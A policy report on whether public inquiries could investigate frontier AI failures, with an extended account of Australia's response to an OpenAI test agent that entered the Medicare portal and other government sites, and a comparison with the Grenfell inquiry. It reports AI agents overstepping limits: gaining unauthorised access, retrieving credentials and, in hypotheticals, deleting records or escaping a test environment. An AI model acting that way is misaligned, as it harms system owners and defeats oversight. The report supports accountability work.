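# Could a Public Inquiry Investigate a Major Frontier AI Failure?

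## What public inquiries do, and what a frontier AI failure would require of them

A public inquiry is an official, independent investigation into a matter of public concern, and it ends in a published report. In Britain a minister sets it up and chooses the chair, who then runs it independently. British inquiries have covered transport accidents, fires, outbreaks of disease, deaths in custody and the decision to go to war, according to *Public inquiries*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Citing the barrister Jason Beer, the explainer lists three questions an inquiry has to answer: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to stop it happening again. Australia does much of the same work through royal commissions, and many parliaments run their own inquiries through committees of elected members.

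McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) describe inquiries as "principally the tools with which governments can investigate state failures" in *Public inquiries*, a longer study for the same think tank. But in a serious failure of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), the system would belong to a private company, quite possibly one in another country, and the company's own engineers might not be able to explain fully what the system did.

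Existing law would allow the British or Australian government to open an inquiry into an AI company's failure, though it is uncertain how much the inquiry would find out. Under section 1 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005), a British minister can hold an inquiry wherever events "have caused, or are capable of causing, public concern". Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 1902) allows a royal commission into any matter connected with the "peace, order, and good government" of the country. Neither provision requires the inquiry to concern the state's conduct.

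### From announcement to report

In the UK, the minister writes an inquiry's terms of reference after consulting the chair. These terms formally state what the inquiry may and must examine, and the panel can use its powers only within them. After an AI failure, terms that covered only how a British customer used a model would leave out how the developer trained and tested it, which may be where the cause lies.

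The minister also decides whether the inquiry will be statutory, as most British inquiries are. The chair of a statutory inquiry can compel testimony and documents, and refusal carries a penalty. A non-statutory inquiry has to rely on cooperation, but ministers can convert it into a statutory one, as they did with the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system.

According to the Institute for Government, judges or former judges have chaired 64% of British inquiries since 1990. The minister must consider whether the panel as a whole has the expertise for the job. Section 11 of the Act also lets the minister or the chair appoint assessors, experts who assist the panel without being members of it, so a judge could chair an inquiry with machine-learning researchers as assessors.

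Next the inquiry team gathers documents, mostly by asking for them. The official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005) say that panels will usually make informal requests first, and that people have complied with the vast majority of these in the past. But those past inquiries dealt largely with domestic public bodies. A foreign company facing lawsuits in several countries would have stronger reasons to wait for a formal demand, or to refuse one.

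At the hearings, lawyers for the inquiry question witnesses, whom the chair can put on oath. The public can normally attend or watch, and can see the documents. The chair may restrict publication where it would cause harm, which under the Act can include disclosing commercially sensitive information. A developer could therefore ask for a closed session to protect its trade secrets, but commercial sensitivity gives it no automatic right to withhold the material from the panel.

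Before reporting, the inquiry sends warning letters to the people it may criticise and considers their replies. The chair then delivers the report to the minister, and the Act requires publication in full, except for material that must be withheld by law or in the public interest. The chair can also issue interim reports. No one has to carry out the recommendations. McKee and colleagues cite the Thirlwall Inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, which found that public bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations from 29 earlier inquiries.

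### Who can compel what

Other kinds of inquiry divide the work differently. The table gives the usual position for each.

| Body | Who sets it up | What it can compel | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statutory inquiry | A minister in the UK government or a devolved one | Testimony, documents and objects; refusal without reasonable excuse is a crime | Civil or criminal liability |
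| Australian royal commission | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | Testimony, documents, objects and written statements; some commissions can seek search warrants | Guilt or liability, though it can pass evidence to prosecutors |
| Parliamentary inquiry (UK and Australia) | A house of parliament or one of its committees | Witnesses and papers; refusal can be contempt of parliament | Guilt or liability under the general law |
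| US presidential or congressional commission | The president by order, or Congress by statute | Nothing, unless Congress grants the power to issue subpoenas | Guilt or liability |
| Coroner's inquest (England and Wales) | A coroner, whose duty arises from certain kinds of death | Witnesses and documents that bear on the death | Civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person |

Two of these bodies have limits that matter for AI. A coroner's inquest requires a death, so it could not examine an AI system that wrecked a bank's records but hurt nobody. An American presidential commission would be in the same country as several of the largest AI developers, but it might have no power to compel them to provide evidence. The commission that President Obama appointed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill never received subpoena power, whereas the 9/11 Commission, which Congress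 created by statute, had it from the start.

In Britain, section 21 of the 2005 Act lets the chair of an inquiry send a notice requiring a person to give evidence, to produce documents, or to produce "any other thing" for "inspection, examination or testing". The Act predates large language models, but on a natural reading this wording would let a panel demand a working copy of one and have experts test it.

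However, the same section requires the person to have the material in their custody or control, and control means possession or a right to possession. Suppose a developer's British subsidiary only sells subscriptions. The inquiry would need the logs (stored records of what the system received, produced and did) and the model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves). If the parent company holds both and the subsidiary has no right to them, a notice to the subsidiary may produce little more than sales contracts.

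Anyone who fails to comply with an inquiry's demand without a reasonable excuse can be fined or, in England and Wales, imprisoned for up to 51 weeks under section 35. Only the chair can start a prosecution in England and Wales. Under section 36, the chair can also refer the matter to the High Court, which can enforce the demand as though the dispute had arisen in its own proceedings. Witnesses can withhold anything they could withhold from a civil court, such as confidential legal advice, under section 22.

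Section 35 also makes it an offence to destroy a relevant document intentionally, but only "during the course of an inquiry". The offence therefore does not cover logs that a company's servers delete on a fixed schedule in the weeks before a minister sets up the inquiry.

Australian commissioners have stronger powers. A person who ignores a summons or a notice to produce documents without reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison, and a commission can have an absent witness arrested. If its founding document makes it a "relevant Commission", it can ask a judge for a warrant to search premises where it suspects that someone might hide or destroy evidence. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's text defines a document to include any record of information, "however compiled, recorded or stored", which plainly includes logs. Witnesses also cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the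 answer might incriminate them, unless they already face a charge or penalty proceedings over the same matter, but courts generally cannot admit the answer as evidence against them.

An old exception in section 6D of the Australian Act excuses any witness from disclosing a "secret process of manufacture". A developer's lawyers would have good reason to argue that this covers how it trains its models, which is among its most valuable secrets. A commission might reply that training a model is not manufacture. The Act also gives a commission no power to take sworn evidence in another country without an arrangement between the two governments.

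A pending British bill would not close the gap for private firms. The bill, which the House of Commons approved on 14 July 2026 and sent to the House of Lords, would place a legal duty of candour on public officials (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). It would back the duty to assist inquiries with possible criminal sanctions, but according to the Institute for Government, that duty covers only the government, other public bodies and their officials. The company that built a failed AI system could therefore wait for a notice, even though an official who bought the system would have to volunteer what went wrong with it.

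### Inquiries, courts, regulators and safety investigators

Other bodies may investigate the same event as an inquiry, but they have different jobs. Courts decide who is liable. Section 2 of Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 forbids an inquiry panel to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but the panel can still state facts from which readers may infer it.

Regulators enforce standing rules in their own field and can punish breaches. Spain's data protection authority, for example, fined the Spanish company Plastic Forte for using facial recognition without proper consent, which an inquiry could not have done. But a data protection authority has to find a breach of data protection law, and it may not have the power to investigate why a model behaved as it did. An inquiry with broad terms of reference can investigate everyone involved, including the developer, the customer and the regulator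 that missed the warning signs.

Safety investigators, such as the Dutch Safety Board, are permanent expert bodies that look for the causes of accidents and leave it to others to assign blame. McKee and colleagues describe the Board as an independent body that carries out short investigations, has legal powers to secure cooperation, and has a legally defined purpose of preventing accidents or limiting their effects. The Board was given the Dutch Covid-19 inquiry and held no public evidence sessions. The British Covid-19 inquiry had held more than 200 days of public evidence sessions by the end of 2025 and was still going.

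After a big enough disaster, all of these bodies may want the same witnesses. Criminal investigations commonly delay British inquiries because people who risk prosecution may be unable to testify without incriminating themselves. Section 13 of the Act also lets a minister suspend an inquiry until other proceedings finish. An inquiry into any AI failure that involved a crime would face this problem early.

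### Three hard examples

In this report, a major frontier AI failure is an event in which one of the most capable models contributed to serious harm, or got out of its developer's control in a way that could have led to serious harm. Three hypothetical examples cover most kinds of failure this definition includes.

The first example involves an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as using websites or running code. Suppose a logistics firm in one country rents an agent to reconcile its invoices. Without being told to, the agent gains access to a port operator's network in a second country and deletes shipping records there. Actions like these, which neither the developer nor the user intended, are called misaligned behaviour. The port operator has the damaged machines, the logistics firm has the instructions it typed, and the developer, in a third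 country, has the logs and the model. An inquiry in the port's country would therefore start with the damaged machines but very little of the evidence needed to explain what happened.

In the next case, someone does intend harm. They spend weeks asking a model for help contaminating a city's water supply, then carry out the plan, and people die. Police can identify the attacker, but an inquiry would find it harder to establish the model's role. It would need to find out whether the model supplied something the attacker could not have found in a library, whether the developer's tests had shown that it would give such help, and whether staff saw the conversations and did nothing. The answers depend on private records of one user's conversations and on internal test results. They also depend on a judgement about what the attacker would have managed alone, which no document can settle.

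The last failure may have no victims. A developer is testing an unreleased model when it gets around the limits on its test environment and reaches the open internet. Staff notice some hours later and shut it down. Perhaps nothing came of it, or perhaps the model copied something or left something behind. British law would allow an inquiry, since the event is surely "capable of causing" public concern, but a minister would first have to hear about it, and the company employs every witness and holds every record.

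By comparison, in an ordinary government scandal where officials ignored a warning and then covered it up, the government that orders the inquiry also controls the departments under investigation. Most of the files and witnesses are within the country. When a civil servant makes a bad decision, there is usually an email or minute giving the reason, or at least a person whom counsel can press for one.

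An AI company's owner is private and answers to shareholders, and much of the evidence may lie under another country's law. The third difference, which has less precedent, is that a log may show every command an agent ran without showing why the model chose those commands. If investigators ask the model, it will probably give a fluent explanation, but they can't be sure that the explanation describes the process that led to the action. They can't safely rely on the developer's engineers instead, because the engineers may be guessing too. Past inquiries have dealt with machinery that was hard to understand, but somebody had usually designed each part for a purpose and could explain it. Training produces a large model's weights without anyone choosing them individually.

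### Who has investigated AI harms so far

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count of investigations into AI-related incidents. It examined responses by people and institutions to 1,060 incidents, using entries from before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers maintain mainly from news reports. It found a formal investigation in 357 cases, about a third. Regulators and government bodies led 220 of those investigations, media organisations 77 and AI companies 72 (the figures overlap because some incidents had more than one investigator). Auditors and oversight boards investigated fewer than 1% of the 1,060 incidents.

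Outcomes varied with the type of investigator. Government bodies could impose fines and bans, and their investigations accounted for 101 of the 114 incidents in which anyone was punished. Journalists exposed problems but rarely achieved more on their own. After the news organisation ProPublica exposed flaws in a system that the consultancy McKinsey had built to analyse violence at New York's Rikers Island jail, the jail kept using it. Companies that investigated themselves often kept the results private. The design company Figma, for example, never fully disclosed what it found when it reviewed an AI feature that seemed to copy existing designs.

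These numbers are rough. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, for most of the sorting. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 87% of the time about what kind of action followed an incident and 79% of the time about who took it, so the figure of 220 could be considerably too high or too low. News reports also miss whatever companies and officials do quietly. The category "regulators and government bodies" does not separate public inquiries from regulators' ordinary casework, so the count cannot show how many public inquiries into AI systems there were, if any.

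Most of the incidents are very different from the three examples above. They include misuse of facial recognition, deepfake pornography and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer. In many such cases a regulator can establish the breach without understanding how the model works internally, as with the question of whether Plastic Forte had consent. The study therefore gives good grounds for expecting regulators to respond first to a frontier AI failure, but little evidence that they, or anyone else in government, could explain one.

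### Reach, technical capacity and speed

Whether an inquiry could explain such a failure depends on three things, and it needs all of them.

Reach is an inquiry's ability to obtain evidence and witnesses. It depends partly on legal powers, but a company can also open its records voluntarily, whatever the statute provides. The evidence must also still exist. For an AI system, the evidence and witnesses would normally include the logs, the exact version of the model, the instructions and tools it had at the time, the developer's test results and the staff who made the decisions. An inquiry that obtained only the company's own summary of these would not have adequate reach.

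Technical capacity is the ability to work out what the system did and why. At a minimum, investigators have to reconstruct the sequence of events from raw records. They also need to run the model under similar conditions to see whether it repeats the behaviour, and to assess the developer's account independently. British law allows for expert assessors and testing, as described above. Finding the experts is harder, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them, or recently did. Section 9 of the 2005 Act bars a minister from appointing a panel member who has a direct interest in the matter or a close association with an interested party, unless the connection could not reasonably be thought to affect impartiality. This rule does not apply to assessors, so an inquiry could take technical advice from a developer's former employee, but it would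 then have to persuade the public to trust that advice.

An inquiry needs speed so that its findings arrive while they still matter. Completed British inquiries since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, long enough for a developer to replace the model several times. An interim report could come much sooner. But speed matters most right after the failure, when the logs are still on the servers and no inquiry has been set up to request them.

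## Australia's inquiries into the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was training and testing got into an Australian government website without being told to. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The agent seems to have done little damage, but it had acted outside its developer's control inside a government computer system, and most of the evidence about it belonged to a private company overseas. Two parliamentary committees and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then considered the case as they looked into AI risks, and a senator obtained the government's messages about it.

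### From the breach to the announcement

The website is the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement, including the model's task, which was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding them, it discovered a way to gain non-public access to the service and went through technical information and source code. According to OpenAI, it was still looking for the spending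 figure.

The agent entered the Medicare portal at about 4 or 5 am eastern Australian time on Friday 19 June, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The agent had first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another federal body. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave the date as 18 June. Both dates can be right, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

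In July, after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing what its agents had done in earlier training and testing. Its security team had documented the Medicare episode by 12 August, but OpenAI told no one in Australia for another four weeks. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, offering a briefing and "supporting evidence".

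Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email almost 36 hours later, during its daily review of the inbox on Friday afternoon. The team began checking the claim on Monday, and on Tuesday 15 September it confirmed, with help from penetration testers, that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese made it public on 24 September at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly.

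By then 97 days had passed since the intrusion. OpenAI's staff took up to 54 days to find the episode in their records and another 29 to write to Services Australia, and the last 14 passed within the Australian government. No minister could have opened an inquiry during the first 83 days, because no minister knew about the intrusion. If OpenAI had deleted the records of its June runs after a month, its August review would probably have missed the incident.

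### What the agent obtained, and where the accounts differ

The government and OpenAI agree that the agent reached material the public could not normally see, and neither has found evidence that it obtained anyone's medical records. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Albanese later called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, but said that a similar event elsewhere might have more serious consequences.

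OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. On 10 September, the company told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials. In a public statement 18 days later, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics".

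The two descriptions may differ for innocent reasons. OpenAI's reviewers may have found more as they continued, or the email may have referred to users' passwords and the statement to keys that the system itself used. OpenAI holds the logs that would probably settle the question. Services Australia had to decide in September how urgently to act, and the first description it received was the milder one.

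The number of affected websites also grew. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, the company apologised for its models' access to several government sites. Gibson reproduced its list of four:

- At Services Australia, the model ran commands and wrote files as well as retrieving material.
- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool and received configuration details, operational logs and website metadata. OpenAI said that it did not access individuals' crime records.
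- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved the configuration of a reporting system and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to get past access controls, and the material they did download appeared to be public already.

By 6 October the known total was at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had reported a sixth, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a post on an AI incidents blog. For most of these sites, the public knows only what OpenAI has chosen to describe, and the list could still be incomplete.

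The two sides also described the delay differently. Ministers said in November that "the disclosure was inadequate", which OpenAI had already admitted. The government did not stress that its own agencies had taken nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, a fact that became public only when a minister tabled the messages on 23 November.

### Four routes to the facts

The bodies that examined the case had different powers and got their facts from different people. Times in the table start from Albanese's announcement on 24 September.

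| Investigation | What it could demand | Who supplied the facts | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry into AI and data centres | Witnesses and papers, though it sent the two chief executives written requests | Neither chief executive attended | Hearing after 7 days |
| Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Witnesses and papers | OpenAI, through a senior executive and a written submission | OpenAI's evidence after 12 days, final report within 61 |
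| Rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Its terms of reference mention no power to compel anyone | The agencies involved, and what OpenAI had told them | Recommendations after 47 days |
| A senator's request for documents | The government's own correspondence | Officials, ministers' staff and OpenAI, in messages they wrote at the time | 60 days |

### The Senate inquiry

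When it began, the Senate inquiry was about the effects of AI and data centres on Australian communities, industries, water and energy, not about rogue agents. After Albanese's announcement, its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. "There are serious questions for Sam Altman to answer," she said in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

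Neither Altman nor Amodei attended the Senate hearing on October 1. Both companies blamed the short notice, since the invitations had arrived late the previous week, and Anthropic asked for another date, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Short notice is a reasonable excuse for a chief executive on the other side of the Pacific, but OpenAI sent a representative to a different committee in Australia the following week. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, pointed out that that committee had not asked for either chief executive.

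So OpenAI had some choice over who would question it and whom it would send. The Senate committee could in principle have followed its request with a summons, but a parliament has little power to compel a foreign executive who stays abroad. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry had the same problem with overseas witnesses.

### The joint committee and Jason Kwon

Both houses of parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, five weeks before the public heard about the breach. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) described it as an opposition initiative that the government had backed. OpenAI's security team had already documented the Medicare incident when parliament created the committee, which would later question the company.

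The committee was able to question OpenAI quickly partly because it already had members, a broad subject and a reporting date of 30 November. Its first hearing took place 12 days after Albanese's announcement. A royal commission would have needed commissioners, terms of reference and staff before it could call its first witness. If the breach had come to light a year earlier, no such committee would have existed.

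OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted that Altman's absence spared the company some attention. Kwon was senior enough to make admissions on its behalf. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and said that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". Staff had delayed, he said, because they wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it would be better in future to warn people even with partial information, and to go through the right channels so that more of the government knew.

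Kwon then agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. The agency ran the portal, yet it apparently noticed nothing for almost three months. A country that relies on detecting such incidents itself may never find out that it has something to investigate.

The same difficulty affects claims that nothing happened. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that the company had looked for cases of its AI interacting with Australian government systems without authorisation and had found none. That may well be true, and Anthropic had reason to be careful, since its agents had hacked other organisations' websites. But the committee could have tested the claim only by obtaining the company's records and finding people able to search them.

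Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. He said the company would support a law requiring developers to report similar incidents, and suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites.

### Advice in a week, a final report in November

The committee sent Albanese more than six pages of recommendations on 12 October, six days after Kwon's evidence and before its final report. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also proposed that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them, and that the government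 immediately review the protections on its own data.

Placing independent experts inside companies would address the weakness that Kwon's evidence exposed. An expert already working inside OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare episode in August, and could have told the Australian government without waiting for the company to decide how to explain it. The benefit would depend largely on whether the expert could report without the company's permission.

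The letter also led to a complaint about the committee's independence. David Pocock, an independent senator, said an adviser in the prime minister's office had checked and marked up a copy before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the markings, which included several suggestions and the word "fine" next to some passages, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey of the governing Labor Party, and her opposition co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted that it was working independently.

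It is hard to tell whether or how much this changed the letter, and members from both main parties had agreed to it. But the government's own slowness was one of the issues, and an adviser to the prime minister had apparently commented on the advice in advance. Ministers appoint a statutory inquiry, but after that it has more distance from them.

The committee had delivered its final report by 24 November, meeting its deadline. It made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. They included a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI and an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had announced two weeks earlier. Others covered payment for copyright holders, consultation with workers and help for small businesses. Parliament had asked the committee for a general inquiry into AI, in which the Medicare breach was one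 topic. A detailed reconstruction of what the agent did would have to come from the government's review, if it came at all.

### The rapid review

The government published terms of reference for that review on the day of Albanese's announcement. Under the *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) would decide whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to deal with a cyber incident involving AI. It would look at reporting duties, agencies' roles, AI firms' obligations, the adequacy of existing offences and the security of government networks. The terms did not require the reviewers to establish why the model behaved as it did, or to examine it themselves.

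The department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. This gave it far more technical knowledge than a parliamentary committee has. But Services Australia, whose staff had left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half, was helping to review how the government had handled it. The review was not a public inquiry as defined here, because the people who ran it were not independent of the events.

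On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it held back the report behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The department had published the full text by early December. Until it did, the public could not check the reasoning behind the recommendations.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, but described its engagement since then as constructive. It found the government's procedures well designed for malicious cyberattacks but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials had been unsure how new the incident was, so no one considered its wider policy and legal implications early on.

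That finding fits the timeline well. The cybersecurity team, which was working through an inbox of public tips, treated OpenAI's message as a report of a website flaw. It checked the flaw and started to fix it, as was its job. The AI Safety Institute would have been much more interested than the team in the fact that an AI system had found and used the flaw without instructions, but the email was not addressed or copied to the institute.

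Several recommendations are meant to make information available sooner. The reviewers asked the government to consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to be reported within set times. They also suggested legal protections for companies that report incidents or near misses. These protections could persuade a hesitant company to report early, but depending on their wording, they might also stop a later inquiry from using what the company had said.

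Going by its contents page, the report spends about two pages on what happened and two on what the government did. Most of the rest covers how Australia should prepare for the next incident. The reviewers wrote that AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' capabilities and behaviour, and they treated close cooperation with those companies as the foundation of Australia's approach. They recommended working with a taskforce that OpenAI had set up for Australia and exploring staff exchanges with AI firms. These are practical ways to learn more, but they rely on the goodwill of companies that the government may later have to investigate.

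### The taskforce and the legal question

After the breach, the government also set up a taskforce, which by early October was considering whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. Only this line of inquiry could have led to a prosecution, and criminal investigators usually have stronger powers to seize evidence.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian was reporting by 10 November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over its agent's entry into the Medicare portal. Prosecution would be difficult because computer crime laws generally assume a person who meant to get in or knew they had no right to, and OpenAI maintained that nobody had intended any of it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

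The reviewers therefore asked officials to explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached his government's proposed laws. The outcome has one advantage for an inquiry, which is that OpenAI's staff had less reason to stay silent for fear of incriminating themselves, although the company could still expect civil claims and scrutiny from regulators elsewhere.

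### The tabled messages

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman of Western Australia. Most of the timeline above comes from these documents, including the hour of OpenAI's email, the unread inbox and the nine days before the news reached the prime minister's office. They also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

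These messages are better evidence of the delay than anything ministers or executives said afterwards, because people wrote them before they knew anyone would investigate. Kwon had apologised for the company's slowness in October, and ministers had condemned it in November, but neither he nor they had much reason to dwell on what happened after the email arrived. A senator's request brought that out, without any hearing or panel of experts.

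But Gallagher could table only what OpenAI had sent to the government and what officials had written about it. She had no access to the discussions among OpenAI's staff between 12 August and 10 September, when they were deciding whom to tell and what to say. Those discussions would show whether the company was gathering facts, as Kwon said, or whether someone argued for keeping quiet. An inquiry with the power to compel internal documents would ask for records of these discussions first.

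### What public questioning added

The case gives some support to the view that ordinary political scrutiny can deal with an AI company. Less than two weeks after the public learned of the breach, a senior executive flew in from the United States, apologised in person, explained the delay and supported mandatory reporting. The committee sent its advice within another week, far sooner than a typical British inquiry reports.

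However, some of this would probably have happened without the hearing. OpenAI had published its apology eight days earlier and had already promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response taskforce. Kwon's opening statement repeated parts of that apology almost word for word. By then Albanese had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman, and Hanson-Young had publicly demanded that Altman appear, so the company was already under pressure. The hearing itself made a smaller but still valuable contribution by drawing out Kwon's reason for the delay and the admission that Australia might never have found the breach by itself.

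The technical account is weaker. Services Australia's staff independently confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability, and the agency's records might show some of what the agent did there. But those records would not show what task OpenAI had set, which safeguards it had removed or whether other agents had done the same thing elsewhere, so Australia relied on OpenAI for that information.

OpenAI said the model was looking for a spending figure and took unauthorised steps to get it. This is plausible, particularly since the agent had just tried another health agency. But OpenAI had never released the model, so outside experts could not have repeated the task to test this explanation without the company's help.

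None of the investigations described here was a royal commission. A royal commission could have demanded OpenAI's records under threat of prison and appointed machine-learning experts to study them. These powers would have been a real improvement in Australia, but the threat of prison would have been much less effective in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

Australia did have something OpenAI wanted. AI companies see the country as a good place for data centres, partly because of its land and renewable energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The department's reviewers recommended encouraging AI firms to bring research and training to Australia "in order to maximise leverage" over them. Staff, computers and records inside the country would be easier for an inquiry to reach. But a government that has worked hard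 to attract those investments may be less willing to order an inquiry.

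## The Grenfell Tower Inquiry and witnesses beyond its reach

Australia's committees had to rely largely on OpenAI's willingness to answer their questions. The British inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire had stronger legal powers, but it still depended on whether a foreign company and its staff would cooperate. The fire killed 72 people in a London block of flats on 14 June 2017. The French subsidiary of the American metals company Arconic had made and sold the building's cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a combustible plastic.

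### The Arconic witnesses

The inquiry wanted to question four people in France and Germany. Claude Schmidt ran the French subsidiary, Claude Wehrle had led its technical sales support team, and Gwenaelle Derrendinger had worked in internal sales. Peter Froehlich, who lived in Germany, had been product manager for the panels. In November 2020 all four were refusing to give oral evidence, according to CTBUH (2020), an international organisation for tall buildings.

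The witnesses relied on a French blocking statute of 1968, a law that forbids people to give certain evidence to foreign authorities except through official channels. As amended in 1980, it covers economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical information sought as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. Requesting or disclosing such information is an offence unless a treaty or another law allows it. The witnesses said they feared prosecution in France if they answered questions in London.

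In the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Day 87* (2021), a hearing transcript, the inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, said that Arconic had at first used the statute to withhold documents as well. The inquiry got most of these documents from the Metropolitan Police rather than through its own powers. The police, who were conducting a criminal investigation, served a European Investigation Order, which authorities in EU countries use to obtain evidence from one another, and Arconic then disclosed most of its documents.

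In March 2020 Arconic told the inquiry that the statute also prevented all its potential witnesses from testifying, even those who lived outside France. By then the UK's Attorney General had given witnesses an undertaking that offered some protection from prosecution in Britain over their answers, but it had no effect on French law. The British Foreign Office therefore raised the matter with the French government, and the talks lasted months.

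On 7 December 2020 the French government replied in a diplomatic note that the statute did not appear to cover the inquiry and, in its opinion, did not prevent Arconic's employees from being questioned. It also said that only the French courts could interpret the criminal law, so it could not promise anyone immunity. The inquiry sent the note's assurance to the witnesses' lawyers, but Derrendinger and Wehrle confirmed that they still would not attend, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding company witnesses refuse to attend inquiry*.

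On 20 January 2021, ten months after Arconic raised the objection to oral evidence, Schmidt agreed to testify without the conditions he and the company had previously demanded. Deborah French and Vince Meakins, two Arconic witnesses who lived outside France, also chose to testify after taking independent legal advice. Wehrle, Derrendinger and Froehlich turned down a final request.

Millett called their refusal unreasonable. An inquiry is not a court and cannot decide liability, so he very much doubted that the French statute applied. Even if it did, English courts would expect the witnesses to show a real risk of prosecution, and none of the three had offered evidence of one. Their lawyers said they could not advise a client to risk committing a crime. That is a fair point from an individual's perspective, because a former sales assistant had little to gain by testifying, and even a small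 risk of conviction may have seemed too much.

Documents made up for part of the missing oral evidence. The inquiry had most of the company's files and written statements from the three people who stayed away, and it published many of the exhibits. Its *Deborah French* page lists a letter from Wehrle to a firm called Genius Facades about the ratings the panels had achieved in British and European fire tests. Such a letter can show what Arconic told another company about fire safety, but the inquiry's lawyers could not ask Wehrle what else he knew when he wrote it, or who had approved the wording. Millett hoped that Schmidt could answer many of the outstanding questions.

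An AI company's internal messages would be useful in the same way and have the same limits. They might show that staff discussed a worrying test result in March, for example, without showing why nobody acted on it.

### A summons that crosses a border

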